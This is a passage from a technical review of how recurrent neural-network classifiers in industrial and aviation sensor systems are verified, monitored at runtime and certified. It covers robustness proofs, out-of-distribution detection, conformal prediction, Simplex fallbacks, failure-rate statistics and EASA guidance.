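Choosing a suitable network can avoid some of the precision loss in interval analysis. In a minGRU, a simplified GRU, the gates depend on recent inputs but not on the hidden state. The update therefore multiplies each state by a number between 0 and 1, so intervals lose no further precision from one step to the next, although computing the gates still loses some. For such networks, Xie and Alanwar derive certificates that cover any number of repetitions of a perturbed input pattern, and the computation required does not grow with the number of repetitions. On one text task, small minGRU models trained for these certificates kept an accuracy above 80%. However, they retained no detectable trace of a document after 4,096 further tokens, so long-range robustness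 may come with a loss of long-range memory.

A different approach is to limit how strongly the network can amplify any error. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute a number $L$ such that

$$\lVert y'_T-y_T\rVert\le L\,\sqrt{\lVert h'_0-h_0\rVert^2+\sum_{t=1}^T\lVert x'_t-x_t\rVert^2}$$

for any two input sequences and starting states. They tested it on networks that predict the levels in a simulated system of tanks. For short sequences, $L$ was about 1% above the largest amplification they could find by searching, and for longer ones about 30%. Unlike most methods, this one allows for errors in the starting state, which matter if the controller often resets the network.

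Because $L$ applies to all input sequences, it also limits how abruptly the output can change in operating conditions that nobody has recorded, but it doesn't show that the output is correct there. It treats all errors with the same Euclidean norm over the sequence alike, which makes it weak against a constant sensor offset. If the correct class leads by 1 and $L$ for that lead is 2, the norm of the error must stay below 0.5 to guarantee that the classification doesn't change. For one sensor, a constant offset must therefore stay below 0.05 over 100 steps and below 0.005 over 10,000.

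For long sequences, a statistical guarantee may be all that is achievable. Bonassi and colleagues relied on one to choose the number $N$ of random simulations for their acid-neutralising tank. If

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+1\Big),$$

then, with confidence $1-\beta$, a new input sequence has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of producing an output above the largest one simulated. Their 2,964 runs of 2,000 steps each give $\epsilon=1\%$ and $\beta=10^{-6}$. This is much weaker than a proof, since one sequence in a hundred may still exceed the limit, and the new sequences must come from the same distribution as the random ones.

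*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that networks only four units wide can carry out any computation if they run repeatedly on their own output. In exact arithmetic and with no limit on running time, deciding whether such a network will ever reach a dangerous state is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in every case.

### What an undecided result means

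An undecided result means that the verifier found no proof, either because a harmful perturbation exists or because the limits are too loose. The 931 undecided queries of Jacoby and colleagues are therefore not necessarily failures, and a certified share of 67% doesn't mean that the network is wrong 33% of the time.

Engineers can narrow the uncertainty about how much sensor error a classifier tolerates by combining proof with a search for the worst perturbation. If a verifier certifies a trace for errors of up to 0.02 and a search finds a harmful error of 0.05, the true limit is between the two, and a report should give both numbers. The gap doesn't matter if the sensor's tolerance is 0.01. If the tolerance is 0.03, the engineer needs a tighter verifier, a better sensor or a more robust network.

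### Proofs about sensor systems

Recent work on real sensor systems has mostly used networks that are not recurrent. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied a system that detects faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that control its orientation. The system estimates friction from measurements of speed and torque and summarises changes in friction as histograms. Two networks, each with ten hidden ReLU units, classify the histograms. The networks are small enough that the verification solver always either proves local robustness or finds a counterexample.

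The proofs start from the histograms because nobody had designed the earlier processing to be verifiable. A certificate for small changes in a histogram does not directly cover small changes in the measured torque, which could alter several histogram bins at once. The same problem affects recurrent classifiers. When Ryou and colleagues replaced linear limits with plain intervals in only the preprocessing of their speech tests, the share of recordings certified at −80 decibels fell from 70% to 20% for the version with the closest planes.

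Scaling the signals can also complicate verification. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) examines a convolutional network at CERN that helps to align a crystal in the particle beam, using readings from a beam-loss monitor. The system scales each window by its own mean and standard deviation, so a change in one reading alters all the scaled values. Verifiers need special approximations for this step. The study also examines whole scans instead of single windows, and finds attacks that cause misclassifications to persist across neighbouring windows, so requiring several consecutive positive windows might not filter them out.

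### Small perturbations and physical ranges

A serious objection to all this work is that it proves the wrong property. Recurrent classifiers mostly fail because the machine, the load or the user has changed, not because someone has altered each reading by 0.01. The LSTM in the two mines lost nearly half its precision with a new person and a new phone, and a certificate covering small changes to the original recordings could not have been used to predict that loss. Training for larger certificates might even remove memory that the classifier needs.

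Engineers can choose the set of inputs that a proof covers so that it corresponds to a physical question. Longuet and colleagues asked experts which disturbances matter for reaction wheels and identified noise, a linear trend, missing data and a change of amplitude. A data sheet may state that a pressure sensor is accurate to within 0.5% of its range, and a proof for all errors within that limit answers a question that reviewers would ask in any safety review.

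Describing the sensor error physically can also make the proof easier. Suppose the three-step network has a recurrent weight of −0.8 and an alarm threshold of 0.57. If each reading can have an independent error of up to 0.1 in either direction, errors that alternate in sign can lower the score to 0.562 and suppress the alarm. If the error is instead a constant offset $b$, so that $x'_t=x_t+b$ with $|b|\le 0.1$, the score stays between 0.587 and 0.613 and the alarm always triggers. Star sets and linear bounds can carry $b$ through all the steps as a single shared unknown.

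Longuet and colleagues also define sets of inputs for which the classification is certain, so a proof doesn't have to start from a recording. For a pump, one could try to prove that the alarm sounds within 200 steps whenever vibration stays above a stated limit, at every load from 0 to 100%. Such a proof would cover loads missing from the training data.

Formal verification works for conditions that engineers can write down as ranges of readings, such as sensor tolerances, offsets, dropouts and hard physical limits. It doesn't work for conditions such as a bearing from another manufacturer or a plasma at higher power, because nobody knows in advance which readings those will produce. If engineers could describe every fault as a set of readings, they could often use that description as the alarm instead of a network. For a small classifier with a short memory, it is worth trying to prove that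 errors within the sensors' tolerance cannot change the decision.

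## Monitoring and fallback in operation

No test or proof covers conditions that nobody has thought of, and a plant that runs for years will probably reach some of them. Engineers therefore add protections that work while the classifier is running. A monitor checks whether the classifier's scores are likely to be reliable. If they aren't, a simpler fallback takes over: a rule that shuts the plant down, a cautious controller or a human operator.

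### Detecting unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to recognise inputs that differ from the training data. It computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that a chosen share of recordings similar to the training data, such as 99.9%, passes without a flag. Those recordings should come from machines left out of training, because a network's outputs on its own training data are unusually regular.

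Range and consistency checks apply limits from data sheets and physics to the raw readings. A pressure can't be negative, and two flow meters on the same pipe must agree within their combined tolerance. Such checks catch broken cables, frozen sensors and changes of unit like the one in the DIII-D database. They miss cases where every reading is plausible but the combination is new, as with a worn pump running at full load for the first time.

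**Distance checks** compare the classifier's internal features with those from training. For a recurrent classifier, the features can be the hidden state $h$. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

$$d(h)=\min_k\sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average hidden state for class $k$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. A deviation counts for more in directions in which the hidden state rarely varies. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a simpler version that counts how many neurons are outside the bounds set in training.

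Distance checks fail when the network gives unfamiliar inputs familiar features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because nothing in the training had required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. In recurrent networks, saturated units can also hide a sensor fault. If a faulty sensor pushes the input of a tanh unit from 5 to 50, the unit's output stays at almost exactly 1, so the hidden state can look normal even though a range check on the sensor signal would easily catch the fault.

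**Reconstruction error** is the difference between a window of readings and the version an autoencoder produces after compressing and reconstructing it. Developers train the autoencoder on healthy data and set the threshold near the top of the range of errors it makes on other healthy data. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (Afifi, Elhendawi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to temperature and pressure signals from a hydraulic actuator on a test bench, one sensor at a time. The LSTM autoencoder found 90.2% to 99.6% of the anomalies, with F1 scores from 0.931 to 0.998, while an autoencoder without recurrence found 24.9%.

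These scores are weak evidence about real faults. Afifi and colleagues labelled a reading anomalous if it exceeded the sensor's mean by more than three or four standard deviations, so applying that rule directly would get a perfect score. The rule also treats low readings as normal, so a sudden loss of pressure would not count as an anomaly. Yet a baseline that also measures distance from the mean in standard deviations had an F1 of 0.003, which suggests that it used different settings from the labels. Afifi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can miss slow degradation and that sensor drift may require a new threshold.

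An autoencoder can also reconstruct abnormal data perfectly, as Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove for linear networks in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. Suppose two pressure sensors always agree and read between 0 and 1 in training. A simple autoencoder can store their average and output it twice. Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 then produce an error, but readings of 10 and 10, ten times the training maximum, produce none. An LSTM autoencoder is less prone to this failure because its hidden state is bounded, which normally limits its output too. It may still reconstruct abnormal readings that lie between two familiar operating regimes.

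**Ensemble disagreement** compares the outputs of several networks trained with different seeds, settings or sensors. The threshold again comes from familiar data. This method fails when all the networks have learned the same shortcut. More training data can make the problem worse. Li and colleagues found that detection based on uncertainty about a model's weights deteriorated as the data grew, because the plausible models became more alike.

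### Results on industrial machines

Goodarzi, Schauer and Schütze (2025), in *Robust Distribution-Aware Ensemble Learning for Multi-Sensor Systems*, compared these approaches on six condition-monitoring tasks. For each sensor, they trained 100 convolutional networks with different settings and kept the best five. They then joined the class scores of all the networks into one long list and measured its distance to the nearest list from the training data. They counted any operating condition absent from training as unfamiliar. The last column shows how many unfamiliar inputs passed unnoticed when the threshold let 95% of familiar inputs through:

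| Task | Sensors | AUC | Unfamiliar inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical axis | 11 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Hydraulic accumulator | 17 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Hydraulic valve | 17 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Paderborn bearings | 4 | 0.92 | 21.7% |
| CWRU bearings | 4 | 0.82 | 45.1% |
| Ultrasonic inspection | 3 | 0.76 | 61.7% |

Detectors based on a single network accepted about 90% of unfamiliar inputs on average. A detector that used only the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the raw signals ranked second overall, though its results varied greatly between tasks. It needs almost no computation, so it is a sensible baseline for any learned detector.

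The ensemble's advantage may depend on having many sensors, since all the perfect results come from machines with at least 11. The results are also slightly optimistic, because the team chose to use one neighbour after comparing several values on the unfamiliar data. The team also counted every flag in new conditions as a success, although the valve classifier's accuracy there ranged from 33% to 85%. In operation, some of those flags would have taken control away from a classifier that was mostly right.

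None of these networks was recurrent. *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of detectors on time series and found that most of the leading ones performed poorly, though those based on deep features looked more promising. It therefore seems unwise to assume that a detector developed for images will work on sensor traces.

### Calibration

A low score for the chosen class could also trigger the fallback, but the threshold has a clear meaning only if the scores are calibrated. Among decisions with a calibrated confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct. The expected calibration error measures the average gap. It sorts $N$ decisions into bins by confidence and computes

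$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{N_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $N_m$ is the number of decisions in bin $m$.

Temperature scaling, a common correction to a network's confidence, divides the raw outputs by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose $T$ on held-back data. With two classes and $T=2$, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The order of the scores stays the same, so the correction can't improve the AUC of a single network. A value of $T$ fitted to familiar data may be wrong after the data shift.

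Poels and colleagues used a form of temperature scaling on their 52 models of the TCV plasma and reached a calibration error of a few percentage points. They could label time steps almost without error after discarding the least confident quarter. This is very useful for building a database but less so for a controller, because accuracy was lowest within 5 ms of a change of state, which is often when the controller has to act.

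### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single class with a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier. The developer takes $n$ labelled examples that were not used in training and computes $s_i=1-p_i$ for each, where $p_i$ is the probability the classifier gave to the true class. If $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, the limit $\hat q$ is the score at position

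$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. For a new input, the set includes every class whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$.

With 19 calibration examples from a pump monitor and $\alpha=0.1$, the limit is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.62, the prediction set includes every class with a probability of at least $1-0.62=0.38$. An input with probabilities of 0.90 for healthy, 0.07 for worn bearing and 0.03 for leak gives the set {healthy}. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.41 and 0.09, the set is {healthy, worn bearing}, and the controller could respond to this ambiguity by slowing the pump.

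The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 positions, so it is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, or 90%. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but an inaccurate one will produce large sets.

A 90% coverage target for prediction sets is an average over all inputs. If 1% of inputs belong to the dangerous class, the sets could omit that class every time it occurs and still meet the target. Developers can set a separate threshold for each class, but a useful threshold for the dangerous class needs at least 9 dangerous examples for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. These examples must come from separate events, not from several windows of signal from one failing bearing.

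Time series break exchangeability because neighbouring time steps are dependent and the distribution can change. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz et al., 2025) shows that weak dependence lowers coverage only slightly if the process is otherwise stable. In the paper's simulations of forecasts with a 90% coverage target, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction stayed close to 90% on stable processes, but fell to about 84% when the mean of the series jumped just after calibration.

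Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, restored the coverage in that simulation. It adjusts the error rate $\alpha_t$ used to build the sets after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next sets larger, and a run of correct sets makes them gradually smaller. Replacing old calibration errors with recent ones also restored the coverage. So, according to Stocker and colleagues, did giving the later calibration errors more weight, which is hard to explain because all of those errors came from before the jump.

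Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever the data do, the share of misses over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma=0.005$, the bound is $181/T$, so it takes 18,100 steps to guarantee that the average miss rate is within one percentage point of the target. The misses can still be concentrated in the dangerous periods. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that an unexpected shift can make the prediction set at that moment almost certain to miss. The method recovers afterwards, but that is too late if the first miss destroys the machine.

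The method also needs the true answer after each step. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a delay of $\tau$ steps splits the updates into $\tau$ separate sequences, each updated once every $\tau$ steps, so the guarantee takes roughly $\tau$ times as long to reach the same precision. The delay matters less if conditions change slowly relative to its length. If inspectors check only a random share $p$ of the outcomes, a version described in *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) multiplies each update by $1/p$ to compensate. But a shutdown can prevent the true answer from being observed at all, as happened on JET.

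### The Simplex design

In the Simplex architecture, a complex, unverified controller runs the plant under normal conditions. A monitor watches the plant and hands control to a simple, verified controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller doesn't need to do everything the complex one does. A pump's backup controller, for example, might only slow the pump and stop it.

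Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a motor-driven arm that balances a pendulum upright. The complex controller is a small neural network without recurrence. The monitor computes an instability index from the angles and speeds $x$,

$$I=x^\top Px,$$

where the matrix $P$ describes a region from which the safe controller can bring the pendulum back. The safe controller takes over when $I$ reaches 1 and returns control when $I$ falls below 0.1. The gap between the two limits prevents rapid switching back and forth. In the original Simplex design, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the safe controller kept control for good.

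The monitor runs every 2 ms and also checks that the network's output is recent, so a delayed output can trigger the fallback. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.976 ms, only 0.024 ms less than the controller's 4 ms cycle. The network runs on a separate operating system, so a crash there doesn't stop the monitor or the safe controller.

A single bad command could still push the pendulum from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. Nesti and colleagues note that the monitor should test the predicted next state, but they left this out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the safe region was cautious. More generally, the safe controller must be able to recover the plant from any state it can reach while the system detects the problem, switches controllers and acts.

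Simplex works well when the classifier is used to improve performance. If a pump runs faster whenever the classifier reports a healthy bearing, a verified rule can still stop the pump if vibration exceeds a fixed limit, regardless of the classifier's score. Simplex gives much less protection when only the classifier can recognise the danger in time. For example, a tokamak alarm that detects a slow rise in radiation may have no simple substitute. The monitor can then shut the plant down whenever the input looks unfamiliar, but only if shutting down is safe and affordable.

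### Delay, false takeovers and missed ones

A lower monitor threshold catches more problems but causes more false takeovers. Requiring several flags in a row removes isolated false ones but delays the response. Suppose a monitor makes ten decisions a second, flags 5% of familiar inputs and 80% of unfamiliar ones, and must react within one second of a change in conditions. If all decisions were independent, the results would be:

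| Flags required in a row | Shortest time to takeover | False takeovers per hour | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 1,710 | almost none |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 4.3 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.01 | 34% |

The flag rates are close to the averages of the six industrial tasks, so the usual benchmark threshold would be useless for a continuous monitor that acted on every flag. Requiring three flags in a row before acting looks like a reasonable compromise, but it removes few false flags when they come in runs, as the classifier's false positives can. Misses also tend to persist. A detector that accepts 20% of unfamiliar inputs may accept every input from one condition in five, and waiting for more decisions doesn't help in those conditions.

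The right balance also depends on the costs. If $p$ is the probability of danger, $C_M$ the cost of a missed takeover and $C_F$ the cost of a false one, taking over is cheaper on average when

$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If a missed takeover is 999 times as harmful as an unnecessary one, the fallback should take over when the probability that it is needed exceeds 0.1%. Checking whether a classifier's probabilities are accurate at that level would take thousands of independent examples, which few developers have.

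### Validating the monitor

A learned monitor needs as much validation as the classifier, so adding one only moves the problem. It depends on its training data, its thresholds can become outdated, and developers cannot test it on every unfamiliar condition. They should at least test it on conditions they did not use to choose it. Li and colleagues found that training a network with an extra "unfamiliar" class helped only when the new inputs resembled the examples used for that class.

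Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring a monitor's effect on the whole system by the safety it adds, the hazard that remains and the availability it takes away. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft. Three kinds of monitor used together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with a loss of availability of about 0.3.

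The objection applies less to the rest of the design, because range checks, trip rules and simple controllers need no training. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an approach that verifies mainly the backup, the monitor and the switch, so that the complex controller needs less verification. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) goes further and replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. These checks still need a reliable way to predict how the plant will respond.

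Even an imperfect monitor helps if it fails in different situations from the classifier. If the classifier makes a dangerous error in 1% of demands and the monitor misses 10% of those errors, a dangerous error goes undetected in 0.1% of demands. But if the monitor uses the same saturated sensor or the same hidden state, it may miss nearly all of the errors, and the rate stays close to 1%. A separate sensor with a fixed trip limit may therefore add more safety than a second network, provided the limit leaves enough time to act.

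## Failure-rate evidence and certification requirements

Monitors and fallbacks reduce the chance that a wrong score causes harm, but some risk remains. Safety rules for industrial plants and aircraft set numerical limits on that risk, most often a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. The strictest limits are far lower than any practical test can demonstrate, so regulators also ask how the developer built the system and chose the data.

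### Safety targets

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. If a function runs continuously or has to act more than once a year, each level limits its dangerous failures per hour. If it has to act less often, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
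|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

AMC 25.1309, the official European guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, allows a given catastrophic failure about once in 10⁹ flight hours. This figure comes from accident history, in which serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and about a tenth of them came from failures of aircraft systems. That gives a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for system failures, which the guidance divides among an assumed total of about 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft, leaving 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

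These limits apply to a whole function, from the sensor to the valve, and the calculations behind them mostly cover random hardware failures such as a broken wire. For software, the standards require a stricter development process at the higher levels instead of a measured failure rate. In aviation, that process starts from written requirements, and the developer shows that the code meets each one. The individual weights of an LSTM can't be matched to requirements in this way. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that the existing standards don't suit learned systems because they are developed from data rather than from requirements.

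Many classifiers are far from meeting these limits. The live alarm on EXL-50U missed 9 of 51 disruptions, or 18%, so it would not reach even level 1 as an on-demand function.

### What failure-free hours can show

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. A failure-free test rules out a rate at 95% confidence if a system with that rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time:

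$$e^{-\lambda T}\le0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\lambda\ge\frac{-\ln0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

$T$ hours without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about $3/T$. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 10 million hours therefore takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or some 3,400 years on one unit. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to 47 million hours. Demonstrating the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours.

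Most of those hours are uneventful, so an alarm could be tested faster on faults alone. If a dangerous fault develops once in 10,000 hours and the alarm misses one fault in 1,000, the rate of missed faults is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The same formula works for counts of faults instead of hours, so 3,000 faults without a miss would support a miss rate of one in 1,000. Waiting for 3,000 natural faults would take the same 30 million hours, but engineers can stage faults much faster on a test bench or in a simulator. The result then depends on how closely the staged faults resemble natural ones. Measuring false alarms still requires long recordings of normal operation, because staged faults provide no evidence about them.

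Test hours must resemble real use as well. Let $t_i$ be the share of the test spent in operating condition $i$, $u_i$ the share of real use and $\lambda_i$ the failure rate there. If no $u_i$ is more than $r$ times the matching $t_i$, then

$$\lambda_{\text{use}}=\sum_iu_i\lambda_i\le r\sum_it_i\lambda_i=r\,\lambda_{\text{test}}.$$

For example, if a pump runs at full load for 5% of its life but only 0.1% of the test, $r$ is 50 and the failure-free test shows only that the failure rate is below $150/T$. If the test never included full load, it sets no upper limit on that rate. Dependence between hours also weakens the evidence, because a year in one operating regime may have an effective sample size close to one.

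Retraining restarts the count of operating hours because new weights make a new classifier, which can be much worse than the old one in some operating regimes. If 1,000 pumps run continuously and receive a retrained network every month, each version runs for about 730,000 hours, which supports a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. However long the operator continues this way, no version will run for enough hours to show a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Changing the alarm threshold, the sensor model or the number format of the weights also restarts the count, although an engineer may be able to prove that a small change is harmless.

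### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Two papers from 1993, written before neural networks were widely proposed for such uses, made the classic argument that very low software failure rates cannot feasibly be demonstrated. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered three ways to demonstrate rates of 10⁻⁷ per hour or lower. Direct testing takes too long. Models that extrapolate from the failures found during debugging need similarly long tests to produce meaningful predictions. Combining several separately written programs would help if they failed independently, but confirming that independence takes as much testing as demonstrating the failure rate directly.

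Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference between failure rates. After $T$ failure-free hours, the assessor's belief about the rate has the density $Te^{-\lambda T}$, and the probability of another $t$ hours without failure is

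$$\int_0^\infty Te^{-\lambda T}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

For $t=T$ this probability is one half. If the test is the only evidence, a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through a second year. To be 99% sure that it will run for one more year, we would need 99 years of operation without a failure.

The argument is correct, and nobody has found a statistical trick that avoids it. The replies all bring in something besides the test itself.

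**Prior evidence** is the most general of them. An assessor may have reasons, such as a simple design or a formal proof, to think a system is probably good before the test starts. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution over failure rates, which nobody can really justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the prior and assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed this method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

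Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that the rate is at most $\epsilon$ with probability $\theta$, and wants to show that it is at most $p$. The least favourable prior puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, where a bad system is most likely to survive the test. After $T$ failure-free hours,

$$\Pr(\lambda\le p)\ge\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon T}+(1-\theta)e^{-pT}}.$$

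Suppose the failure rate must be below $p=10^{-7}$ per hour. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that it is at most $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ reaches 95% confidence that the requirement is met after 8.3 million failure-free hours, instead of the 30 million needed without a prior. An assessor who is only 50% sure beforehand needs 32.7 million hours, so a prior this weak doesn't help.

The gain is much larger if the system might be free of faults. If the assessor is 90% sure that it can never fail, the expected failure rate after the test is at most about $0.04/T$, and 400,000 hours are enough for an expected rate of 10⁻⁷. A fleet of 1,000 units accumulates these hours in under three weeks. This works for a rule that stops a pump above a fixed vibration level, because an engineer can check every line of it. The same confidence is hard to justify for a trained network, because every network in the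 comparisons so far has missed some faults. The method therefore helps mainly with the simple parts of the system.

Fleet data shorten the calendar time. A thousand pumps collect 30 million hours in 3.4 years, but the operator must keep the classifier unchanged throughout and notice every miss. Fleet hours can't justify the first installation because they come after deployment. An operator can start with a few units under close supervision and expand as failure-free hours accumulate. This is a reasonable plan for pumps but doesn't help with ITER, which is the only machine of its kind.

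Redundancy lowers the reliability required of each channel. If two channels fail independently and each misses one demand in 1,000, both will miss the same demand about once in a million demands. A few thousand tests of each channel are then enough to support the one-in-a-million figure for the pair.

### Why redundant channels fail together

The weak point of redundancy is the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program from one specification, and the experimenters ran all the versions on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

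Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier why this should happen. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let $d(x)$ be the probability that a randomly developed channel fails on input $x$. Two channels developed separately both fail with probability

$$\mathbb E[d(x)^2]=\big(\mathbb E[d(x)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(d(x)\big).$$

The first term on the right is the joint miss probability if the channels failed independently, and the variance can only add to it. Suppose 1% of faults are hard to detect, and each channel misses 10% of those and no others. Each channel then misses 0.1% of all faults. If the misses were independent, both channels would miss one fault in a million, but they actually miss one in 10,000.

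This model almost perfectly fits networks that differ only in their random seed, because changing the seed corresponds to using a separate programming team. The networks share their data, labels and sensors, so some inputs will be hard for all of them. A vibration trip and a temperature trip respond to different physical effects, so they are more likely to fail on different faults. Even they can fail together if they share a power supply or if the same technician calibrates both incorrectly. Engineers cannot prove independence for very low failure rates, but they can test each channel on the demands that the other misses.

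### What European aviation asks of a learned classifier

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in describing the evidence it wants. Its main document so far is Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024. The paper is not binding, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but EASA can apply it to individual certification projects until formal rules exist.

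The levels describe the relationship between the system and its user. At level 1 the system assists a person, and at level 2 it can decide and act under human oversight. At level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. An LSTM that warns a pilot about engine vibration would be at level 1. One that shuts the engine down within milliseconds would probably be at level 3, because no pilot could intervene in time.

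The central idea of the Concept Paper is learning assurance, which replaces the tracing of requirements to code. It covers all the steps a developer takes to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence in the result. Werner and colleagues explain how much of this depends on the operational design domain, which EASA defines separately for the learned component. The aircraft's own domain might list altitude and outside temperature. For a vibration alarm, the component's domain would add such things as signal amplitude, noise, missing samples and the time since the last restart, with the range and distribution of each. The developer uses this list in several ways:

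- It determines which data the developer must collect, and whether the dataset is complete and representative.
- It is the basis for estimating how well the model generalises.
- It defines which inputs count as unfamiliar, so that the developer can specify what the system does when they occur.

In its Concept Paper, EASA asks applicants for quantifiable bounds on generalisation and a check of those bounds on test data. The theoretical bounds for recurrent networks are too loose to be useful, so in practice an applicant would have to rely on statistical estimates from held-out machines, which are valid only for machines of the same kind. EASA is aware that methods are lacking, and its research project on machine-learning approval, MLEAP, studied generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

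In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions that a regulator might ask a developer. How did the developer select and label the data, and are they representative? Does the validation cover abnormal and borderline conditions as well as normal ones? After deployment, how will the operator detect drifting data, falling performance and unexpected behaviour? The developer must also link the answers to the aircraft's safety assessment, where targets such as 10⁻⁹ apply. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough if that person has no workable role.

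Werner and colleagues note that EASA sets objectives without specifying which tools or methods meet them. They developed a method for seven of these objectives and applied it to a collision-avoidance system, but they state that the seven are not enough for a complete case.

### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover data-driven systems that assist people or work with them. A recurrent classifier trained on labelled traces falls within that scope if a person oversees it, but a fully automatic protection system probably does not. In Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway*, the pilot-training company CAE says the proposed requirements are high-level and independent of any technology. A developer would therefore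 have to work out how they apply to a hidden state or a restart.

Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that the consultation was due to last three months, but EASA's list of consultations shows that it stayed open until 10 March 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules). Comments closed on 12 August.

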